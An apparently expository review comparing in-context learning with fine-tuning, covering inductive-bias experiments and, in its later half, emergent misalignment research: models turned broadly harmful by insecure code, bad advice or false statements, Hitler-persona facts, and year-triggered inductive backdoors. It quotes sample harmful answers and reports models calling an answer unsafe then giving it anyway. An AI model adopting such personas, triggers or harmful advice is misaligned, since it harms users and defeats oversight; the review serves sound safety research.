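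Many earlier comparisons broke at least one condition. According to Ghosh and colleagues, several studies that favoured fine-tuning used different models or different numbers of examples for the two methods. Some that favoured in-context learning trained the fine-tuned model very little. For instance, Yin and colleagues made a single pass over the data, and Awadalla and colleagues made two to five.

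Researchers had been comparing in-context learning in models like GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to fine-tuning in models like RoBERTa-large, with 350 million. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) removed this mismatch in size by comparing both methods on the same seven models from the open OPT family, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each model got 16 examples of a task such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

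They then tested the models on sentence pairs that reveal whether a model relies on shared words to judge if one sentence follows from another. For example, "the nurse thanked the pilot" does not follow from "the nurse was thanked by the pilot", though the two share nearly all their words. In ordinary examples, shared words and valid inferences often occur together, so this is close to a test with ambiguous features.

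On these pairs, after 16 examples from one data set, fine-tuning was 12 percentage points more accurate than in-context learning at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points more accurate at 13 billion. At 30 billion, in-context learning was 2 points more accurate. On a second data set, the gaps were 9, 8 and 0 points. The smaller models had mostly failed to learn the task from the prompt, so their results reflect ability more than which rule the models favoured.

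How well the fine-tuned models generalized could also depend on which saved version the researchers kept. When they kept the version that did best on ordinary pairs, only the largest models did well on the pairs with shared words. Smaller models also did well when the researchers chose the version by its performance on the pairs with shared words. Versions from a single training run can therefore generalize differently, so the bias of fine-tuning depends partly on when training stops.

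### Rules and exemplars

Much of the interest in differing biases goes back to an experiment with small networks. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) asked whether transformers generalize by a rule or by resemblance to examples they have seen.

Their test can be illustrated with coloured objects. Suppose a learner sees that red round objects and red squares have the label A, and that blue squares have the label B. Colour alone explains these labels, so a learner that prefers the simplest rule will give a blue round object the label B. A learner that goes by resemblance is equally likely to answer A or B, because the new object shares its colour with the blue squares and its shape with the red round objects.

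The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on artificial stimuli, each a list of 64 numbers with two features. When the labels stayed fixed throughout training, the network stored them in its weights and followed the rule every time. To study learning in context, they trained a network on sequences that reassigned the labels each time, so it had to get them from the examples. This network relied entirely on resemblance, although nothing in its training favoured resemblance over rules.

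Training on sequences that only the rule could solve changed the in-context preference, so that the network followed the rule in context too. Chan and colleagues then gave the same test to pretrained language models, with words for colours and shapes as inputs and nonsense words as labels. A model with 70 billion parameters leaned partly towards the rule in context, one with 7 billion leaned less, and one with 1 billion went almost purely by resemblance. The largest model also preferred colour to shape when the examples supported both equally, whereas children learning new words tend to go by shape.

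The title's contrast between context and weights therefore holds for the small networks, but the language models were tested only on information in context. Chan and colleagues did not fine-tune them, because controlling what was in their weights would have required expensive retraining. The result for weights also comes from training the small networks from a random start, which is closer to pretraining than to fine-tuning.

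### Learning an artificial language

Ghosh and colleagues made the broadest matched comparison, testing 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They used artificial languages because these could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data and a parser can determine exactly which strings belong to them. The main language consists of strings of digits. A top-level symbol expands into lower-level symbols through several layers, and each symbol has two equally likely expansions. In the lowest layer, one symbol becomes either 1 2 3 or 3 1, another becomes 6 5 or 6 4 5, and a third becomes 8 7 or 9 8 7.

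The models got between 1 and 1,024 strings, without any instructions. The researchers fine-tuned them for up to 50 passes over the strings and kept the best pass. For in-context learning, they put the strings in the prompt up to 16 times and kept the number that worked best, which was usually one. They did not search widely over learning rates or batch sizes, so other settings might have given better fine-tuning results.

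To score in-context learning and fine-tuning on the same scale, they took correct strings and made wrong ones by changing, adding or deleting one token. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct string has a lower loss than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing losses this way cancels out a model's general tendency to assign high or low ones.

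After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. In-context scores varied far more: with up to 32 strings, the average ranged from 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families to 0.59 for Llama 3, and the older Llama-2-7B did better than the newer Llama-3.1-8B. On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning beat in-context learning in most models, though three models of about 7 billion parameters did nearly as well in context.

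Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B accept very long prompts, but as more examples were added, their in-context losses stopped falling well before the prompt was full, and later rose.

When the digits were replaced with other tokens, in-context learning did worst with tokens that the model had barely seen in pretraining, although the grammar was the same. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to this change. A preference measured in context may therefore partly reflect the model's familiarity with the symbols, which is hard to detect when an experiment uses only one set of them.

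Ghosh and colleagues tested off-distribution generalization by changing one to five of the bottom-level rules and scoring the models on the altered languages. In-context learning and fine-tuning did about equally well, and both did well only on the altered language closest to the original. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning loses its advantage once the language changes.

That tie is hard to interpret as evidence about inductive bias. The nearest altered language replaces 1 2 3 with 1 3 2. Every string has at least five places where this expansion has an even chance of appearing, so at least 31 strings in 32 contain it and break the original grammar. A model that had learned the original language perfectly should have rejected those strings. The test therefore measures how well a model ranks strings when nearly all of them break the original grammar, rather than which of two rules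 it chooses when both fit the training data.

### What correlated losses can show

To measure shared bias more directly, Ghosh and colleagues computed each test string's loss under in-context learning and under fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets of losses. The correlation was positive but stayed below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew.

A positive correlation is weak evidence for a shared bias because both modes start from the same pretrained weights. If the pretrained model assigns a low probability to some sequence of digits, that sequence will probably have a high loss in both modes, at least until the model has learned a good deal. The strings also differ in how predictable they are, and any competent learner will have a higher loss on the less predictable ones.

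The measure also misses the inputs that matter most, which are those where two candidate rules disagree. The test strings come from the language that the models learned and are not designed to include such disagreements. Suppose one learner classifies objects by colour and another by shape, and both are a little less confident about pale objects. Their losses on the ordinary red round and blue square objects correlate perfectly, but they give opposite labels to every red square.

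The fall in the correlation could have a duller explanation than diverging biases. Suppose a string's loss is the sum of a part that both modes share and a part peculiar to each mode, and that these parts are independent. If the peculiar part has the same variance in both modes, the correlation is

shared variance / (shared variance + peculiar variance)

If the variance shared by the modes is 4 and the variance specific to each mode is 1, the correlation between them is 0.8. If learning reduces the shared variance to 1 and leaves the specific variance unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.5, even though the modes differ from each other as much as before.

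Something like this could happen in the digit language. Each of its shorter strings results from 23 choices between two options, so an ideal learner would have a total loss of 23 × 0.693, or about 15.9, on each string. These strings have 30 to 45 digits, and if each digit is one token, the ideal loss per token is between 0.39 and 0.47 for 96 per cent of them. Once both modes have learned the language well, their losses share little variation, and small differences specific to each mode can dominate the correlation. The losses of two ideal learners would correlate perfectly, so the fall in correlation does show that at least one mode has not reached the ideal exactly.

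It would also help to know how well a mode correlates with itself. If each mode's losses change somewhat from run to run, the highest correlation one can expect between modes is

√(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between two runs of the same mode. If fine-tuning runs on different samples of strings correlated at 0.7 and different prompts at 0.8, even identical biases would produce a correlation of only about 0.75. A value "below 0.8" could then mean nearly complete agreement.

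Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the study relies on raw loss, which they had argued against using to compare ability. Their objection has less force here because correlation ignores a constant difference in loss between modes. They suggest counting a string as learned when its loss is lower than that of all its incorrect neighbours, then correlating which strings each mode has learned. This would remove some of the shared difficulty, but a test of bias would still need strings on which plausible grammars disagree.

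### Sorting pairs of numbers

Confavreux and colleagues used a task that makes the competing rules easier to see. A model receives two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and answers with a meaningless label, either "Baz" or "Rud". When the pairs are plotted on a grid, a straight line separates the two labels. If the line is at 0 or 90 degrees, only one of the numbers matters. At 45 degrees, the label depends on which number is larger, and at 30 or 60 degrees, it depends on a less familiar combination of the two.

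Llama-3-8B received up to 200 examples of each label, in the same order in context and in fine-tuning, and then gave an answer for all 10,000 possible pairs. Accuracy rose at a similar speed in both modes and ended at a similar level. Judging by accuracy alone, one would have concluded that the model learned the same thing in both modes.

Maps of the answers looked different. In context, the model tended to extend a label along a row or column of the grid, so a pair that shared a number with an example often got that example's label. Its answers also leaned towards the diagonal, as if it were answering "which number is larger?" The line that best fitted them was steeper than the true line when the true line was at 30 degrees, and shallower when it was at 60 degrees. These tendencies were strongest with few examples, but traces remained at 200 examples per label.

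Accuracy is a poor guide to this sort of bias because the rules agree on most pairs. A line at 30 degrees through the middle of the grid disagrees with the diagonal on only about 11 per cent of pairs, so a model that compared the numbers instead of applying the true rule would still be right about 89 per cent of the time.

After SFT, the model also did better at 0, 45 and 90 degrees than at other angles, but the pull towards the diagonal was weaker than in context. For this family of tasks, in-context learning and fine-tuning seem to share some preferences but differ in their strength. This is about the best evidence so far that in-context preferences carry over to fine-tuning. Agreement in direction may not be enough, though, since examples that overcome a weak preference may be too few to overcome a strong one.

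The order of the examples could override everything else in context. When the two labels strictly alternated, the model continued the alternation in all ten sets of examples. It therefore gave every pair it was tested on the same label, even pairs that the prompt had listed with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. Fine-tuning on each pair as a separate example gives the model no sequence of labels to continue, so the prompt contained a possible rule that the training data did not.

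Confavreux and colleagues also compared the activations produced by SFT and in-context learning. After SFT, the activations in the middle layers had collapsed into two clusters pointing in opposite directions, one for each label. In context, the activations kept much more information about the particular numbers. Low-rank adapters reduced the collapse but did not make the activations resemble those of in-context learning. The collapse means that fine-tuning changed the features, contrary to the fixed-kernel account.

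The researchers suggest that losing such information may explain why SFT sometimes generalizes less well, and they predict that the loss will make the model transfer less well to new tasks. The evidence is only correlational. SFT both collapsed the activations and weakened the pull of the diagonal, but nobody has tested whether preventing the collapse preserves the pull.

The leanings along rows, columns and the diagonal also appeared in Qwen3-8B and, in context, in Gemma 3 12B and 27B. They were weaker when adjectives ordered from bad to good replaced the numbers. This pattern fits a bias from pretraining text, in which people compare numbers far more often than they ask where a pair of numbers lies relative to a line at 30 degrees.

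### Reversals and deductions

Lampinen and colleagues tested what a model can do with new facts, mostly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their best-known test comes from earlier work on the reversal failures described at the start of this report, and uses 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description, and for others the order varies between examples. The model is given a description of someone from the first group and has to choose the matching name from four options.

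The researchers also built data sets from nonsense words. One has a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and tests whether the model can infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. Another has 69 syllogisms, in which two statements about groups imply a third.

The largest dataset describes 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The categories are related as real ones are, but statements such as "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded" are written with nonsense words. The questions cover reversed facts, deductions from two facts, and categories for which the articles state only the larger category they belong to.

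The researchers tested in-context learning by putting a whole data set in the prompt. For the largest sets, they used only an eighth of the articles because the model did worse with longer prompts, so fine-tuning had the advantage of more data on those sets. The table summarizes the results. "Added inferences" refers to a remedy that they tested alongside ordinary fine-tuning.

| Test | In context | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with added inferences |
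|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity reversals | Near ceiling | Near zero | Near ceiling |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Middle | Lowest | Highest |
| Simple syllogisms | Well above fine-tuning | Above chance | Highest |
| Category facts, reversed | Above fine-tuning | Above chance | Often above in-context learning |
| Held-out categories | Little better than fine-tuning | Poor | Still difficult |

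The fine-tuned model scored near zero, below the 25 per cent expected by chance, because it always chose a name that it had seen after a description in training, whatever the description said. It had learned which names come at the end of a sentence, which fits the training text just as well as knowing who did what. The model learned different rules from the same data in context and through fine-tuning, and the rule it learned through fine-tuning did not help it answer the question.

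A reversed fact follows logically from the original, so a careful reasoner who accepts one will accept the other. But the training loss scores only the words that appear, in the order they appear, so a model can predict them perfectly whether it learns the fact in both directions or only one.

Fine-tuning did sometimes generalize. It handled some reversals in the animal-like categories, perhaps because other facts supported the same answer. For example, the training data may include both "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings", and the second fact gives the model another route from eagles to birds. Fine-tuning also handled some syllogisms, but Lampinen and colleagues suspect that word associations were enough to solve them. A model trained on "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z" may associate X with Z without making the inference.

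In-context learning performed much worse when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse in context than after fine-tuning. These results, together with those for rare tokens in the artificial languages, suggest that in-context learning relies more than fine-tuning does on familiar words and capable models.

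In a separate exploratory test, the model had to transform mathematical expressions by an invented procedure. In-context learning did better than fine-tuning with few examples, but its score barely changed as examples were added, while fine-tuning kept improving. As with artificial languages, comparing the two methods at only one number of examples could have given a misleading ranking.

### Adding in-context inferences to the training data

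The remedy in the table uses in-context learning to produce inferences that fine-tuning misses. The researchers prompted a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also put the whole data set in a prompt and had the model work out what each document implied in combination with the rest. They then fine-tuned on the original text plus these inferences.

The model's inferences make implied facts explicit, so the training loss includes them. After training on "glon are less dangerous than femp", the model no longer needs to generalize from "femp are more dangerous than glon". The inferences add no new information about the celebrities or the invented animals, since everything the model writes either follows from the data or is a mistake.

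Splitting the augmented documents into single sentences also improved the results. One possible reason is that the model learns little from a sentence that the preceding text already makes easy to predict. It may therefore learn more from a fact and its rephrasing when they are separate training examples than when they appear together in one.

With this method, a developer can bring the trained model closer to the in-context one by changing the data, so the difference between the modes is not a fixed property of gradient descent. But like context distillation, it works only for inferences that somebody thought to ask for, and any mistakes the model makes in context also enter the training data.

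### Hidden structure spread over many examples

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning when models had to infer information that no single example contained. In one task, GPT-3.5 was trained on distances and directions between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". The training data never included the five places' real names. When asked afterwards what City 50337 was, the fine-tuned models gave the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. They could also answer questions that depend on which country the city is in, such as which food is common there.

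Four other tasks had the same form. In one, the models trained on single coin flips and then had to state the coin's bias. In another, they trained on inputs and outputs of simple functions and then had to write down the function. In the third, each example came from one of two unnamed functions. In the fourth, the models were told whether sums of variables were odd or even and had to find the variables' values. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 beat the baselines in all five tasks, though not always by much.

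In-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on every task. It was essentially no better than the baselines on cities, coins and odd-or-even sums, but it beat them on the two function tasks. With the city data in context, GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 but not as well as a fine-tuned model.

The comparison was not matched. The prompt held at most 200 examples, while fine-tuning used as many as 32,000 that were relevant to a question. The models could not write out reasoning about the examples in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues chose the tasks to demonstrate what fine-tuning can do and did not try to improve in-context learning. They say they do not expect fine-tuning to outperform in-context learning in general.

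The number of examples is probably not the main explanation, though. Going from 10 examples to 200 brought little or no improvement. The researchers calculated that 122 flips are enough to tell a coin with a bias of 0.7 from one with a bias of 0.8 nine times in ten, so 200 are more than enough. Likewise, a few distances are nearly enough to locate a point on the globe. The prompt contained the information, but the model failed to combine it in the single step it was allowed.

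These results may differ from those of Lampinen and colleagues because the tasks depend on different numbers of examples. A reversal or syllogism depends on one or two statements, which a model can look up in its prompt once it has the question. Estimating a coin's bias requires many examples, each of which provides little evidence. Fine-tuning can accumulate their effects in the weights over thousands of updates, while a prompted model has to combine them all at once. However, the two studies used different models and unequal amounts of data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

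Fine-tuned models could also invert functions, giving the input when shown the output, although they had trained only in the other direction. This seems similar to the reversal that fine-tuned models failed at in the celebrity experiments. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned in pretraining to invert simple functions, whereas the link between an invented person and a description was arbitrary. If so, fine-tuned models can reverse relations that connect to something they learned in pretraining, which would also fit the partial success on animal-like categories.

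The city task also gives an unusually clear example of a prior affecting a model's answers after fine-tuning. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 mistook it for Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby cities in Turkey. The model strongly preferred famous cities, so the researchers chose five famous ones for the main experiment. GPT-3.5's in-context answers were too poor to show whether it has the same preference when prompted.

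### How far the preferences agree

Much of the disagreement between in-context learning and fine-tuning in these experiments concerns ability rather than preference. When a prompted model cannot work out a coin's bias, or a fine-tuned model cannot recall a name from a description, it has failed to reach an answer that the data imply. The inference from a humanlike in-context prior to a humanlike trained model concerns which answer a model prefers when the data leave the answer open. Only the tests with two features and with pairs of numbers come close to measuring that preference, and only the tests with pairs of numbers use the same pretrained model both in context and with fine-tuning.

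These results are therefore not enough to estimate a general correlation between the two biases, which would also depend on the tasks chosen. A set made up mostly of number comparisons might show close agreement, since both modes favour the same easy angles, while a set of one-directional facts could show almost none. A useful estimate would require many ambiguous tasks of different kinds, a measure of how often each mode follows each rule where the rules conflict, and repeated runs to separate real disagreement from noise.

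The models are another limitation. The open models fine-tuned in the matched experiments had at most 30 billion parameters, and the commercial models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are several generations old. Larger models did better in context in several of these studies, so the gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning may look different in current models. None of the main comparisons let a prompted model reason at length before answering, and such reasoning could matter most on tasks like the coins and cities. Lampinen and colleagues leave reasoning models to future work.

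The tasks are also very different from the behaviour that developers worry about. A preference for the diagonal is weak evidence of how a model will treat a user, and emergent misalignment suggests that training can change an assistant's broader character in ways that a task with two meaningless labels would not reveal. Akata and colleagues likewise note that it is unclear how their results on number functions carry over to talking with a user or working on code.

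Reinforcement learning (RL) is almost entirely missing from this work. Akata and colleagues used it, but they measured how it changed later predictions in context, and did not compare a model trained on a set of examples with one that read them. A matched experiment is harder to design for RL because the model produces its own data, which changes as it learns. Researchers could record every attempt and score from a training run and put a sample of them in the original model's prompt. Both versions would then have evidence about which behaviour earns reward. Testing them on cases where two explanations of the reward predict different behaviour would show whether they had inferred the same one.

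## Harmful examples in context and in training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This was the first report of emergent misalignment. GPT-4o had learned the broad rule "be harmful in general", not just the narrow rule "write insecure code". Betley and colleagues also put insecure code in GPT-4o's prompt, but saw no sign of the broad rule in that case.

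### Insecure code

The fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) put the rate at about 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. A control model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code alone does not cause the misalignment.

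Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result with GPT-4o. Misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on their own test, in which models complete 240 neutral sentence openings, and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. They also trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples each of secure and insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became reliably more misaligned after training on insecure code. Three others became more misaligned in one of two runs.

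In the in-context test, GPT-4o read up to 256 examples of insecure code and gave no misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues cautioned that more examples might have changed this, since fine-tuning on 500 examples had not produced the effect either. Schreiber and Goldstein's runs support this caution. They tested saved versions of each model during training, and in runs where misalignment appeared, the last version without it had trained on roughly 1,000 to 4,600 examples (8 to 36 steps of 128). The prompts contained far fewer examples, so the null result is weak evidence that in-context learning favors the narrow rule.

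### Bad advice in the prompt

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, found the effect in context with far fewer examples. Their examples paired ordinary questions with bad answers about medicine, personal finance or extreme sports. One answer recommended putting a child's education savings into cryptocurrency. Each of 11 models read 16 examples from one domain and then answered the 48 questions from the original study, except any that touched on that domain. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence, and the researchers counted coherent answers with an alignment score below 30 as misaligned.

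In a second experiment, they replaced the bad advice with false but mostly harmless statements, such as that the colour red angers bulls. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers in both experiments for eight of the models.

| Model | After bad advice | After false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4 | 4.5 |
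| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0 | 0 |

Two older Gemini models reached misaligned answer rates of 9.9 and 11.5 per cent after examples of bad advice. Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking gave no misaligned answers after bad advice, but a few per cent of its answers were misaligned after false statements. Without any examples in the prompt, the judge flagged only one answer across all the models, a grumpy but legal answer from Gemini 3 Pro about keeping a neighbour off a lawn. Gemini 3 Pro gave some misaligned answers after only two false statements, and its rate rose as the number of statements grew to 32.

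The results for false statements leave it unclear which rule the models picked up. One misaligned answer told a user with a hangover to drink more alcohol, a popular but mistaken remedy. A model following the rule "answer with a common misconception" would give harmful answers about health and money without any general tendency towards harm. Other answers are harder to explain this way, such as one telling a user that humans serve the algorithms. The models were also not simply learning to say false things, since Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 32.6 per cent after conspiracy theories but only 3.1 per cent after logical falsehoods, such as a denial that all real numbers are real numbers.

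Mixing in true statements reduced the effect sharply. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 7.9 per cent when a quarter of the statements were true and to 1.6 per cent when half were. This is roughly what one would expect if the model favours rules that fit the examples well, since "always answer wrongly" fits badly when half the examples are true.

### Safety against the pattern

Afonin and colleagues explain their results as a conflict between two habits from training, giving safe answers and continuing the pattern in the context. They sampled the reasoning that models wrote before misaligned answers, and 67 per cent of the samples mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. The models often described an answer as unsafe and then gave it anyway to stay consistent with the examples. Turning reasoning on did not lower the rate of misaligned answers in the two models that the researchers could test both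 with and without it.

If this account is right, telling a model which habit to prioritize should change the rate. The researchers added a short instruction at the start of the prompt and kept the false statements the same.

| Model | No instruction | Prioritize safety | Prioritize context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
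| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

The predicted changes appeared everywhere except in Grok 4, whose rate did not rise when the instruction favoured context. But the test is not very demanding, because almost any theory of these models predicts that asking for safety makes them safer. (Inoculation prompting uses a related idea in training, by adding an instruction to the training examples.)

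The table is more informative about in-context priors. Gemini 3 Pro's rate varied from 1.2 to 41.2 per cent with the same examples, so one can't treat its usual 24.2 per cent as a prior probability of 0.24 for the broad rule. The rate also depends on how strongly the model follows examples in general.

### Why the two studies disagree

Betley and Afonin reached opposite conclusions about in-context learning, but their experiments differed in several ways.

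| | Betley and colleagues | Afonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | 11 Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models |
| Examples | Insecure code, up to 256 | Bad advice or false statements, usually 16 |
| Layout | Earlier turns of a conversation | One message with labelled questions and answers, ending in a blank answer |
| Scoring | A model rates alignment and coherence | Closely follows the same procedure, with GPT-4o as judge |

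The topic of the examples probably matters a good deal. When Afonin and colleagues gave four Gemini and Qwen models 64 examples of insecure code, none of the models gave misaligned answers. The researchers suspect this is because a prompt full of code is too unlike an open-ended question, and Qwen3 Max responded to a user with a hangover by writing a web program. But they didn't test GPT-4o with bad advice, so the choice of model may matter too.

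Layout can make an even larger difference. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight harmful answers in different forms. Misalignment on the general questions was below 1 per cent when the answers were excerpts from documents, and 30 to 32 percentage points higher when they were demonstrations followed by a blank. In one test, an instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate for documents from 0 to 68 per cent. A similar instruction produced no misalignment when the answers were safe.

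Liu and colleagues also placed the harmful answers in the model's own earlier turns. Without an instruction to continue, the rate stayed below 5 per cent for both Gemini and Grok. Betley and colleagues used a similar layout, and that layout might have kept GPT-4o's rate low whatever the examples were about.

A prompt can present a harmful answer either as behaviour to copy or as a document to consult. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can present it only as behaviour to copy, because the loss falls when the model becomes more likely to write the answer itself. This difference has little to do with priors, so a fair comparison of prompting and fine-tuning has to use demonstrations in the prompt. Some models do not continue even these, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect in Liu and colleagues' tests. Nobody fine-tuned those three models on the same answers, so their resistance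 in context is not evidence that they would resist training.

Differences in scoring are a less likely cause of the disagreement, since Afonin and colleagues adopted the earlier procedure. Two members of the team also checked 136 answers by hand and found that the judge missed 9 to 11 misaligned ones and wrongly flagged at most one. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. We can't tell from GPT-4o's 6 per cent after training and Gemini 3 Pro's 21.4 per cent in context which mode favours the broad rule more.

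### Why training finds the broad rule

Harmful medical advice fits the rule "give harmful advice about medicine" as well as it fits "give harmful advice", so something other than the data must lead fine-tuning to the broader rule. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues found that they could train a model to be harmful only in the narrow domain by adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. According to Afonin and colleagues' summary, the general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and was more robust to perturbation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues call these measures efficiency and stability in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026).

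The two-feature model of the coloured objects can show how a penalty would matter. Suppose a network represents general harmfulness at strength 3 and harmfulness about medicine at strength 1, with weights g and n on the two features. Its harmfulness is then

on medical questions: 3g + n
on other questions: 3g

Both weights start at zero, and training on bad medical advice pushes harmfulness on medical questions to 1. Gradient descent ends at g = 0.3 and n = 0.1, so harmfulness on other questions rises to 0.9. The narrow solution, g = 0 and n = 1, fits the training data equally well, but gradient descent doesn't reach it because it is farther from the starting weights, with a squared length of 1 instead of 0.1. Adding a penalty proportional to (3g)², the squared change on other questions, makes the narrow solution the only one with zero total loss.

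The strengths in this example are invented. Soligo and colleagues' results suggest that real models similarly learn general harmfulness more easily than harmfulness confined to one subject. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without using a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and found no run that was clearly less misaligned than another at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the loss fell.

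Insecure code fits this account less well. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the last saved version without detectable misalignment had, on average, already learned 93 per cent of the coding task. If the broad rule were always the easiest to learn, misalignment should have risen with coding skill. Part of the delay may be statistical, because a small rise would not have passed the significance test. But code may also differ enough from advice that a model can learn to write insecure code mostly through features specific to programming. The researchers found it harder to separate learning the task from becoming misaligned with medical training data, which supports this second explanation.

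The account also has to explain why the effect changes so easily. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Others had reported that a little corrective training quickly restored good behaviour, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for response length. An advantage for the broad rule in one data set may therefore partly reflect the style of the data.

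### Pretraining and the spread of misalignment

In the two-feature example, how far harmfulness spreads depends on strengths fixed during pretraining. Testing this in a real language model is hard because researchers would have to repeat pretraining with different text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic world small enough to make that possible.

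A prompt in this world is a sequence of steps, each written as a short string of tokens. A domain determines which steps can occur and how they follow one another, much as a medical question has its own vocabulary. A task determines which steps the model should return. Every task has two possible answers, for example the last step or the first, and the researchers arbitrarily designated one as aligned and the other as misaligned. The experiment then had three stages:

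1. Pretrain a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 on examples that contain a chosen share of misaligned answers.
2. Fine-tune it to give aligned answers everywhere.
3. Fine-tune it on misaligned answers for one task in one domain, and measure the rise in misaligned answers in other domains.

On the hardest task, raising the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 per cent roughly doubled the spread of misalignment to other domains, from about 7 to 15 per cent. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15 and 18 per cent. The spread on the hardest task also grew as a share of the misalignment in the trained domain, from 20 to 37 per cent, so the increase was not just a result of the network becoming more misaligned in that domain.

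So the pretraining mix still affected how the networks generalized after alignment training had taught them to give the aligned answers. Pretraining of this kind might also change an in-context prior, and if in-context learning and gradient training drew on a common prior, it should affect generalization in both. Askin and colleagues didn't test the networks in context, though, and neither answer in their world is harmful, so their result concerns the spread of an arbitrary behaviour in a very small model.

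One pattern appeared in both the synthetic world and ordinary language. When open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters were trained on bad responses for one combination of subject and task, such as medical tutoring or sports summaries, misalignment spread more readily to the same task on other subjects than to other tasks on the same subject. Going from writing code to answering a personal question changes both the subject and the task, which may be one reason that insecure code has weaker effects than bad advice, in prompts as well as in training.

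### Broad changes from harmless facts

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also change a model broadly. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that training on outdated names for birds led a model to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. Training on 90 biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, none of which identified him on its own, led a model to adopt his persona. The paper also describes inductive backdoors, which are triggers whose effects the model infers from other knowledge. One data set uses the *Terminator* films, in which a robot is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995, so the year in the prompt can determine which character the model plays.

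Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested such data in prompts in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler after about six facts and almost always did so after 15. With 32 *Terminator* examples and a prompt that gave the year as 1984, about 30 per cent of its answers were evil, compared with 70 to 79 per cent for GPT-4.1. When the prompt gave the year as 1995, the rate for both models was between about 2 and 8 per cent.

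Bird names had essentially no effect in context, even with 90 examples. Two other data sets from the original paper, about German cities and Israeli dishes, also had essentially no effect. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that in-context learning and fine-tuning can generalize differently from the same kind of narrow data. Berczi and colleagues suggest that in-context learning needs a coherent persona that is common in pretraining text, which a list of bird names doesn't supply. Fine-tuning seems to depend less on such a persona, or it may just combine many weak clues better, as it did with the coins and cities in the experiments on hidden structure.

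Berczi and colleagues also tested whether examples in the prompt could counteract fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then filled its prompt with examples of an ordinary AI assistant answering similar questions. After two passes over the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71 per cent of the time, and the prompt recovered 68 per cent of the lost alignment. After five passes, the model identified as Hitler 99 per cent of the time, and the prompt recovered 14 per cent of the lost alignment.

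The researchers see this as a sign that training and prompts move the same underlying belief, measured in log-odds. The numbers are compatible with that view. A probability of 71 per cent corresponds to log-odds of 0.9, and 99 per cent to 4.6. If the prompt subtracted 3 from both, the probabilities would fall to 11 and 83 per cent, so the same evidence would appear strong early in training and weak later. But the result for bird names suggests that the same facts can still have a much larger effect on a model through one of these routes, training or prompting, than through the other.

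### How deep the change goes

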